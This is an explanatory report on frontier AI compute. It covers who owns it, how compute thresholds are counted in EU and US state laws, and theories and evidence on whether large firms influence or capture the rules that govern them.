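# Whether the owners of frontier AI compute shape the rules that govern it

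## Who owns frontier AI compute and which rules apply to it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The term covers the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs so much compute that only a few firms can pay for it. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

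Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI compute and the models trained on it. Some laws regulate models according to how much compute was used to train them. Others govern which countries may buy chips, or where data centres may be built and who pays for their power. The firms with the most compute have the most at stake in these rules, and they also have the money and expertise to influence them. People disagree about whether those firms get the rules they want. Judging that requires knowing who controls the compute and what rules each of them would want.

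### How to count compute

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. A single calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In a training run, thousands of chips may work for weeks on the same model. They pass data through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the model that turn an input into an output) to reduce the error. Laws use the total number of operations in training, whereas chip makers advertise operations per second. Writers often use "FLOPs" for both, although the first is a total and the second is a rate.

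The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to reach the total. One starts from the model. For many language models the European Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The six is a rule of thumb: for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the forward pass through the model and about four on the backward pass, when the chips calculate corrections. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion operations, or 7.5 × 10^22. The EU's main threshold, 10^25, is more than a hundred times higher.

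The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

The total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of one chip and the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. A hypothetical run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision. If the chips reached 40% of their peak for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the run would use 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in the American state laws. The same chips would pass the European threshold in three days.

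Neither formula specifies which compute a developer must include. If a laboratory generates 100 private samples of artificial data and trains on the best ten, the Commission expects it to count the compute for generating all 100. The total excludes safety tests, exploratory experiments that only taught the staff something, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (a technique called distillation). These exclusions are large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% either way, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually took 1.17 × 10^25 and belonged above the threshold.

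### Compute thresholds in law

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, it remains the reference point for most state bills and was also a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act's requirements increase with the compute used to train a model. Above roughly 10^23 operations, a developer must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can adjust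 the threshold as technology changes.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, sets requirements based on compute and revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt or improve a model). Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a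 single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law.

Compute is at best a proxy for danger, but SB 53 suggests part of the reason a legislator would choose it. The law requires a yearly review of its definitions, which must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Compute does fairly well on the first criterion, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he made the standard objection that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones. Whether such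 thresholds also protect large firms from their rivals is a separate dispute.

Outsiders find this harder to check. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's public estimates (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that California's law would in practice apply to two developers, xAI and OpenAI. Two is almost certainly too few. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that the group has only limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025, so the count of three models is best read as a minimum.

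### Owning, renting and having jurisdiction

Designing AI chips and manufacturing them are separate businesses. Nvidia's designs supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an online guide to the supply chain, lists TSMC, a Taiwanese company, as the manufacturer of Nvidia's most advanced chips and of the chips that Google and Microsoft design.

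Most finished chips go to the large cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out computing by the hour or under long contracts. To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. One of Google's latest chips counts for about 2.3. On this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around five million, roughly a quarter of the world total. Meta owns about a tenth, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own somewhat over a third. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than each of the four biggest American owners.

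Epoch AI estimates these figures from chip makers' revenues, company disclosures and industry analysts' work. They leave out chips smuggled into China, perhaps more than 100,000 in 2024 alone, and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. About 20 million H100-equivalents have been sold worldwide, so smuggling on that scale would not change the ranking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a data centre as belonging to the technology company behind it, even where outside investors hold a share or the chips serve as security for a loan.

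The laboratories that build frontier models are a different set of organisations, and the two best known own almost none of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 look like this:

| Laboratory | Compute in use, millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent company's |
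| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The intervals overlap too much to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. The total is more certain, and the five laboratories together probably used less than half of the AI compute then running. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers outside the top five or to tasks such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see on Google's and Meta's services. A firm's share of the world's chips therefore overstates its share of frontier AI, sometimes by a factor of two.

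A laboratory that rents compute controls it for as long as the contract lasts, and for most regulatory purposes that control is what matters. SB 53 and the AI Act place their duties on whoever develops the model or puts it on the market, regardless of who owns the machines. This report therefore counts a laboratory with a long lease as an owner of compute, though one that depends on its supplier. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. SpaceX and Google, another of Anthropic's main suppliers, both run competing laboratories.

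A state can have authority over compute without possessing any. The EU is the clearest example. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models (Poleg, *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*), yet the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established" in the Union (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a model off that market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). New York's authority covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state. The US government's authority reaches further because it can forbid the export of American chips, and in June 2026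 it used an export directive to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. A county that decides on land and power lines has authority over the data center building.

### What each of them stands to gain

The parties in this chain have different interests, and what each buys and sells reveals much about them. A chip designer earns more when it may sell to more countries. When the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, Nvidia's official exports there stopped and the Chinese company Huawei overtook it as the country's leading source of AI computing power. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200.

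AI laboratories buy compute in a tight market. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Export controls that hurt Nvidia may therefore benefit the laboratories that are its customers, because competitors who can't get chips fall behind and the laboratories might be able to rent those chips themselves.

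Land, grid connections and permits are scarce for cloud companies. OpenAI's rented capacity alone drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. At that scale, a tax exemption or a year's delay in a power connection may matter more to a cloud company than a duty to publish safety reports, which falls on the customers who rent its capacity anyway.

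Governments want both growth and security, which can conflict. The Trump administration has focused on winning an AI race with China and removing what it calls "onerous regulation". But after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered requiring a review of such models before release, then settled for a voluntary one. State governments have their own interests, including the freedom to pass AI laws at all.

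A firm's place in the compute supply chain only roughly predicts its positions on regulation. Google designs chips, owns more of them than anyone, rents them to Anthropic and competes with Anthropic, so almost any rule on compute would help one part of the company and hurt another. A firm's place in the chain also doesn't predict whether it will welcome safety rules. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic later drafted a transparency framework and offered it to legislators as a template.

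### The kinds of rule at stake

| Kind of rule | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Safety and transparency duties | What developers must test, publish and report about their most capable models |
| Preemption | Whether a federal law overrides the laws of the states |
| Export controls | Which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, or access to certain models |
| Data-centre siting | Where companies may build, and who can refuse them |
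| Power and tax rules | Who pays for new electricity supply, and which taxes data centres escape |
| International agreements | What governments or companies promise one another across borders |

A single bill can contain several of these. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, combines safety duties much like California's with a three-year override of state laws on AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A developer might fear the power to block its models and still support such a bill, because one federal rulebook would replace those of California, New York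 and any states that followed.

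## How to tell whether an owner has shaped a rule

If Congress passes a bill that a developer supported, the developer may have brought the bill about, or legislators may have wanted it anyway. A company that loses the final vote may still have weakened the bill considerably before then. Three terms help distinguish these possibilities.

Attainment is how close the final rule is to what an owner wanted, whatever the cause, so an owner can get exactly what it wanted without having influenced anyone. Influence is how much closer the rule is to the owner's wishes than it would have been without that owner. It does not have to harm anyone. Regulatory capture is influence that turns a rule away from the public interest and towards the interest of the firms it regulates.

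### Measuring influence

Imagine a scale from 0, no regulation at all, to 10, the strictest rule anyone has proposed. The owner's ideal rule is at x, the adopted rule is at R, and the rule that lawmakers would have adopted without the owner is at R0. The gap between R and x shows attainment: the smaller it is, the happier the owner. Influence is the difference between two gaps:

influence = |R0 − x| − |R − x|

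The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, whichever side of x it lies on.

Suppose a developer's ideal rule is a 2. If lawmakers adopt a 3 and would have done so without the developer, it gets nearly what it wants, but its influence is |3 − 2| − |3 − 2| = 0. If lawmakers would have adopted an 8 without the developer but adopt a 6 instead, the developer is four points from its ideal and seems to have lost, yet its influence is |8 − 2| − |6 − 2| = 2. Influence can also be negative. If clumsy lobbying annoys lawmakers who would have settled on a 5, and they adopt a 7 instead, the developer's influence is |5 − 2| − |7 − 2| = −2.

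Owners often want different things, so their efforts may cancel out. If one firm pushes for a weak rule and another pushes just as hard for a strict one, the rule may end up where it would have been without either of them. Both firms still had influence, because each stopped the other from getting its way. Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) lists this "counteractive lobbying" among the main reasons influence is hard to measure.

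Another reason is that x may be wrong. Researchers usually learn an actor's stated position, which Dür warns may be strategic. Say a developer publicly supports a rule at 7 while privately pressing for a 2, and lawmakers move from 8 to 6. The developer had no influence if x is its public position, since 8 and 6 are equally far from 7, but an influence of 2 if x is what it privately wanted. The measure is therefore easiest to get wrong for owners that ask for regulation.

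### Working out what would have happened

Nobody can observe R0. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) concludes that researchers can only infer influence, either by matching an actor's success to its resources and strategies or by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the actor had behaved differently.

One substitute for R0 is the reversion point, the situation that would continue if no new law passed. The same three researchers used it in place of R0 in the formula above to measure success in *Interest group success in the European Union* (2015). They held 95 interviews with European Commission officials on 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, and had the officials place 1,043 lobbying participants on scales from 0 to 100, one for each of 112 disputed issues.

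One of the issues was how much noise car tyres may make. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tightening, which the officials placed at 0, also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit for all tyres, placed at 100. The final law was at 75. The manufacturers' score is |0 − 0| − |0 − 75| = −75, and the environmental groups' score is +75. But if the EU would have adopted the full 100 without the manufacturers, their influence was |0 − 100| − |0 − 75| = 25, despite their negative score.

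Across all the issues, citizen groups averaged 25.2 and business −1.8. Dür and colleagues present this as evidence about success, and say they can't rule out luck. It does show that European business often ends up with more regulation than it had before, but not how much more there would have been if business hadn't lobbied.

An earlier draft of the same law is also an unreliable substitute for R0. Using the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 as R0 for the milder SB 53 would attribute the whole difference to the companies. But the governor might have rejected the stricter bill without hearing from them, and legislators sometimes ask for more than they expect to get. Using an earlier draft can also underestimate the companies' influence, if they softened the bill before anyone introduced it.

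Dür compares three methods that researchers use on such problems:

| Method | What the researcher does | Where it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process-tracing | Follows one decision step by step, from a group's demands through its meetings to the final text | Misses influence that left no record |
| Attributed influence | Asks the groups themselves, or expert observers, who had influence | Measures reputation, which participants may inflate or play down |
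| Preference attainment | Compares many outcomes with what each group wanted | Credits groups with outcomes that had other causes |

Reputation can mislead as a measure of influence. In European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups. Because process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, Dür recommends combining the two methods where possible. A conclusion that both support is much safer.

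### When influence becomes capture

Accusations of capture are common, and good evidence for them is much rarer. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Their standard of proof follows from the definition. Anyone who alleges capture should:

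- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in ways effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Much of the classic evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission would come to see things as the railroads did and would shield them from harsher laws. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to do so.

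Benefiting from a rule is no better evidence of having shaped it than having a motive to shape it. The economist George Stigler, who founded the modern theory of capture, argued that a regulation's true purpose could be deduced from who gains by it. But almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so this method will nearly always find a winner, whether or not the winner influenced the rule. When large textile firms stopped opposing American limits on cotton dust, one economist inferred that they valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. The firms might also have stopped because the limits were popular or too difficult to change.

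This standard is hard to meet. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, is probably the American case that comes closest, but even there Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that they may miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it altogether. Capture can produce more rules, but in what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They give the example of American banking regulators, who used preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s to keep state mortgage laws from applying to national banks.

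Whether a developer's influence could be capture depends on what best serves the public, and people disagree about that. The developer that moved a rule from 8 to 6 had an influence of 2, whatever the best rule was. If the public would have been best served by an 8, the developer made the law worse, which could be capture. If the best rule was a 5, because anything stricter would delay useful products without preventing much harm, the same lobbying improved the law and was not capture.

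Carpenter and Moss note that some people would take the repeated choices of democratic majorities as the benchmark, while others would add up costs and benefits as economists do, but they don't settle which is right. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical benchmark, the intent of laws that Congress has passed and courts have upheld. This works well when an agency waters down a law while enforcing it, but it helps little when companies are suspected of shaping the law itself, as they are with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

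AI policy experts disagree widely about what regulation should achieve. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) collected 14 different goals from 17 interviews with them. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews. Beneficial use was next with seven, and some goals, such as privacy and legal certainty, came up in only one. An expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about fairness could disagree about whether the same amendment was capture.

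The objection applies more to claims of capture than to claims of influence, which don't depend on a view of the public interest. Some changes also look bad on almost any view of that interest. For example, an exemption for a single company that makes its models less safe, without making them cheaper or better for anyone else, would be hard to defend on grounds of innovation or fairness.

### Power that leaves less to observe

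So far the examples have involved a bill that somebody wanted and somebody else opposed. The social theorist Steven Lukes argues that power also works where there is no such contest. Lukes (2012), in an encyclopaedia entry on the subject, distinguishes winning decisions, keeping issues off the agenda and shaping what people want. (He also discusses a fourth view, Michel Foucault's, on which power forms people's characters and doesn't simply belong to one group that uses it against another.)

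Winning decisions is the easiest form of influence to study. In the 1950s Robert Dahl and his colleagues looked at disputes in New Haven, Connecticut, to see whether a supposed ruling elite regularly got its way. Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl concluded that no such elite existed. A researcher could do the same for AI by listing votes on safety bills and recording who wanted which outcome.

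The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl had counted only the disputes that reached a decision. Powerful groups can also prevent a decision, for instance by denying a hearing to people with a grievance. If companies persuade a committee chair never to schedule a bill on licences for large training runs, there is no vote to count and no adopted text to compare with R0. A researcher can still look for the people who wanted the bill. But if those people have given up and stopped asking for it, Lukes notes, a researcher using this approach can't tell whether they consent.

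When power shapes what people want, they don't even have a grievance. Suppose a voter opposes safety rules because she believes they would hand victory in AI to China. She may have reached that view by weighing the evidence, or because companies spent years promoting it. She would give a pollster the same answer either way. To estimate R0, a researcher would have to know what she would have believed without the companies' campaign.

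Lukes admits that this form of power is the most contested, since identifying it requires an observer to say that people are mistaken about their own interests. The anthropologist James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and other extreme forms of domination, argued that the oppressed usually see their situation clearly and only pretend to accept it. Some acquiescence also has a simpler explanation. People often adjust their wishes to what seems possible, and powerful groups may encourage this but don't always cause it.

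Lukes disagrees with Carpenter and Moss about whether influence requires intent. For Lukes, the powerful may benefit without acting, because others anticipate their reactions and censor themselves. A legislator who drops a bill because she fears that a cloud company will build its next data centre elsewhere has responded to the company's power, even if nobody from the company called her. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would exclude this case, however much it affected the rules.

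### Who gets their way in American policy

The best-known large-scale attempt to separate influence from attainment is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 questions from national opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. From the answers they estimated support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

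They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood on each question, using this index:

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(A + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and A is the same count for groups against. The logarithm (ln) makes each extra group count for less than the one before. Five groups strongly in favour and none against give an index of ln 6, or about 1.8, while ten strongly in favour and none against give about 2.4.

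Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. The coefficients, which measure the strength of each group's link with adoption, were 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59. When all three were put into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the other two fell only slightly, to 0.76 and 0.56. With the other actors held neutral, a change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30% whether few or many average citizens were in favour.

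Business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups such as trade unions (coefficients of 0.43 and 0.24), mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. A single business group seemed no more influential than a single membership group.

Critics, including Bashir (2015), have disputed the conclusion that average citizens have little or no influence. Rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their preferences was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. A statistical model can separate the two groups' influence only by using the questions on which they differ, and small errors in measuring such closely correlated preferences can make one group's influence look like the other's. Middle-income Americans may also have less to complain about if they mostly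 get the same policies as the rich.

Gilens and Page anticipated much of this. They corrected for estimated measurement error, and they point out that they measured average citizens' views more directly than those of the truly wealthy or of interest groups, which should have biased the results in the citizens' favour. They call the agreement between rich and middle-income citizens "democracy by coincidence", because ordinary people get what they want when they happen to agree with those who have the influence. In the terms used above, average citizens have attainment without influence. Gilens and Page add that the two groups disagree on important issues, including trade, taxes and the regulation of corporations.

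The reply is right in principle, because a group can agree with the winning side without having helped it win. But the statistical difficulty remains, so the near-zero estimate for average citizens deserves less confidence than the finding that interest groups matter. Interest groups' positions were almost uncorrelated with those of either income group, which made their effect much easier for the model to separate.

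Most proposed changes fail in Washington, whoever opposes them. In the study, even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only 43% of the time. So when an AI safety bill fails in Congress, R0 was probably close to no law anyway, and the failure is weak evidence that the companies blocked it. Getting a new law passed is harder than preventing one, so if a law that an owner wanted passes, the owner's part in it deserves a closer look.

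The study can't settle any particular case. All three sets of preferences together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The questions also concern policies prominent enough for a national poll, and few technical clauses in an AI law would be that prominent. Gilens and Page say their results bear most directly on who wins decisions and partly on who controls the agenda, because many of the policies in their data never came to a vote. The results show much less about who shapes opinion. If the rich had persuaded everyone else to agree with them, the survey answers would show the agreement but not how it came about.

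### Early evidence on AI companies

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to apply the theory of capture to AI. In January and February 2024 they interviewed congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, mainly in the United States but also in Britain and the EU. They contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

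| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers and giving them access to compute | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials learn about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
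| Media capture | Paying for content, co-hosting events and befriending journalists | 7 |

Donations came up in only four interviews as an important channel at the time. Agenda-setting, the most common answer, is also one of the harder kinds of power to observe. As an example of it, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than the officials and where groups without engineers have little to contribute.

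Wei and colleagues write that capture can affect the content of rules, their enforcement, or the design of the institutions that apply them. Most of their interviewees worried about content, especially that rules would be too weak or never be made. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. Some feared lax enforcement, although there were few rules to enforce yet, and nobody thought that companies were trying to redesign the institutions. One expert thought that some firms asked for regulation because they sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large firms wanted the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend more.

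Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, and the researchers warn against reading their work as evidence that it was. The interviews are better evidence of which channels exist than of how much each one matters. The sample was small and not random. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which were relevant, so a high count may partly mean that a channel was easy to recognise. Above all, interviews record what people believe about influence, which is the weakness Dür identifies in the attributed-influence method. Later studies use written records. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) uses public comments sent to regulators.

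One European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by raising its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. The final threshold of 10^25 operations reflects a lot of influence if negotiators had planned on 10^24 until the companies objected, but none if they had always meant to choose 10^25. Finding out which happened would require the negotiators' drafts and an account of why they changed them.

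## Whether safety rules protect the largest firms from rivals

A rule that protects the public can also protect established companies, because newcomers may find compliance harder to afford. Critics of AI safety laws often say that large laboratories support the laws for this reason. This suspicion rests on an economic theory of regulation much older than the AI industry.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

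Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to each of five firms and costs the public $5 billion in total. Spread over 250 million people, the cost is $20 each. Most people would spend more than $20 worth of time finding out what the rule does, so they can reasonably ignore it. Each firm has a strong reason to follow the rule closely because it stands to gain $1 billion.

Even people who know about the rule may do nothing, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a $100 million campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it would be worth $200 million to each of the five firms, and any one of them could profitably pay for it alone. An equally effective campaign against the rule would be worth $4 to each member of the public, who would get that benefit even without contributing. Most people will therefore leave the campaign to others,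 which economists call free riding.

Olson's evidence came from American lobbying. In an official index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A single industry is often the only organised group on a question that matters mainly to itself, such as a tax loophole. But on questions that divide the nation, business faces trade unions and other large organisations, and the main manufacturers' association often lost. Olson therefore didn't conclude that business as a whole runs the country.

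The five laboratories that use the most compute are a small group, but Olson's argument also requires a common interest, and they have disagreed on safety laws. Companies that hope to enter an industry share an interest but can rarely organise, according to Olson's later article *collective action* (2008). Companies that have not yet been founded cannot lobby at all. AI start-ups are better placed than most entrants because venture capital funds own stakes in many of them and can lobby for the whole portfolio.

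### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry with political power will usually prefer limits on competition to subsidies. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it until little is left for the original ones, while a limit on entry lets existing firms keep the gains. Stigler proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry with enough power to use the state will seek to control entry.

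"The Theory of Economic Regulation" (Stigler, 1971) reports that the American airline regulator had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies needed federal licences, and more than 5,000 applications arrived each year, yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1959. Industries also used the state against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

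Stigler then tested whether states' truck weight limits followed the interests of the people affected, and found that they roughly did. Limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't yet compete for, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A parallel test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, which he admitted were not robust. According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" when he writes that industries acquire regulation as a rule. That seems fair on his own evidence, since the railways clearly shaped some limits but farmers and road quality mattered too.

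Stigler also found that small firms tend to get more from regulation than their market share would suggest, because they have political allies of their own. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. An AI law that spares small developers is therefore consistent with Stigler's theory, but harder to reconcile with the simpler claim that regulation always favours the biggest firms.

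### Why no industry gets everything

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and found that a politician who wants votes will never give an industry the most profitable rule available. To see why, suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, and production costs nothing. Profit is p × (100 − p), which peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50. Lowering the price to 45 reduces profit only to 2,475.

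The price cut costs the industry 1% of its profit. Customers' gain, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, rises 21%, from 1,250 to about 1,513. Near the price that maximises profit, a politician can please many customers while barely annoying the industry. As long as customers have any political weight, she will set the price below the one the industry wants. Peltzman also showed that she may do best by favouring some customers over others, or by taxing some producers while helping the rest, so the winners are rarely a single economic group.

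A concession to the public or to small companies in an AI law doesn't prove that large developers had no influence on it. A politician may have made the concession while balancing the developers' influence against everyone else's.

As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts, Peltzman later pointed out that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. Few people would conclude from this that governments should stop testing medicines. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 also had high fixed costs, and Peltzman blames them for the exit of many smaller banks. The number of small American banks had already been falling for decades, however, so the reforms can't explain the whole decline.

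### The price of a political favour

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled the exchange between politicians and lobbies directly. In their model a politician cares about two things:

politician's payoff = C + a × W

C is the money the policymaker receives from lobbies, W is society's welfare, and a is the weight she gives it. If a is 3, she will give up $3 of contributions to avoid $1 of harm to society.

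Now an industry asks for a favour that is worth b to it and reduces total welfare by L, after counting the industry's own gain. The politician needs at least aL in contributions to make up for the harm, and the industry will pay at most b, so they can make a deal if b is greater than aL.

If a favour is worth b = $100 million and L is $30 million, it passes when a is 2, because the politician needs only $60 million. When a is 5, she needs $150 million, which is more than the favour is worth, so it fails.

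Suppose that a is 2 again, but a rival industry would lose $50 million from the favour and will pay up to that amount to stop it. The two industries' combined gain is $50 million, less than the $60 million the politician needs, so the favour fails. An economist who didn't know about the rival would see the politician turn down a favour worth $100 million that would do only $30 million of harm, and would infer that a was above 3.3 and that she was more public-spirited than she is.

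Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, used American import barriers from 1983 to estimate how much weight the government gave to welfare and to contributions. They found about 0.98 for welfare and 0.02 for contributions. At that ratio, about 49 to 1, a favour that cost society $1 million would have to be worth $49 million to the industry. They could reject the hypothesis that the government ignored contributions completely. But if politicians care that much about welfare, it is hard to see why industries bother to lobby them.

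Kishore Gawande, Pravin Krishna and Marcelo Olarreaga (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, thought the missing piece was rival lobbies. About half of manufacturing output goes to other businesses as an input, and those businesses want it cheap. When the United States cut its duties on steel in 2006, part of the pressure came from General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler, which had joined forces with Toyota, Honda and Nissan. The three economists estimated a for more than 40 countries, first ignoring such customers and then including them:

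| Country | Estimate of a without rival lobbies | With rival lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Mexico | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| South Korea | 36.7 | 8.3 |
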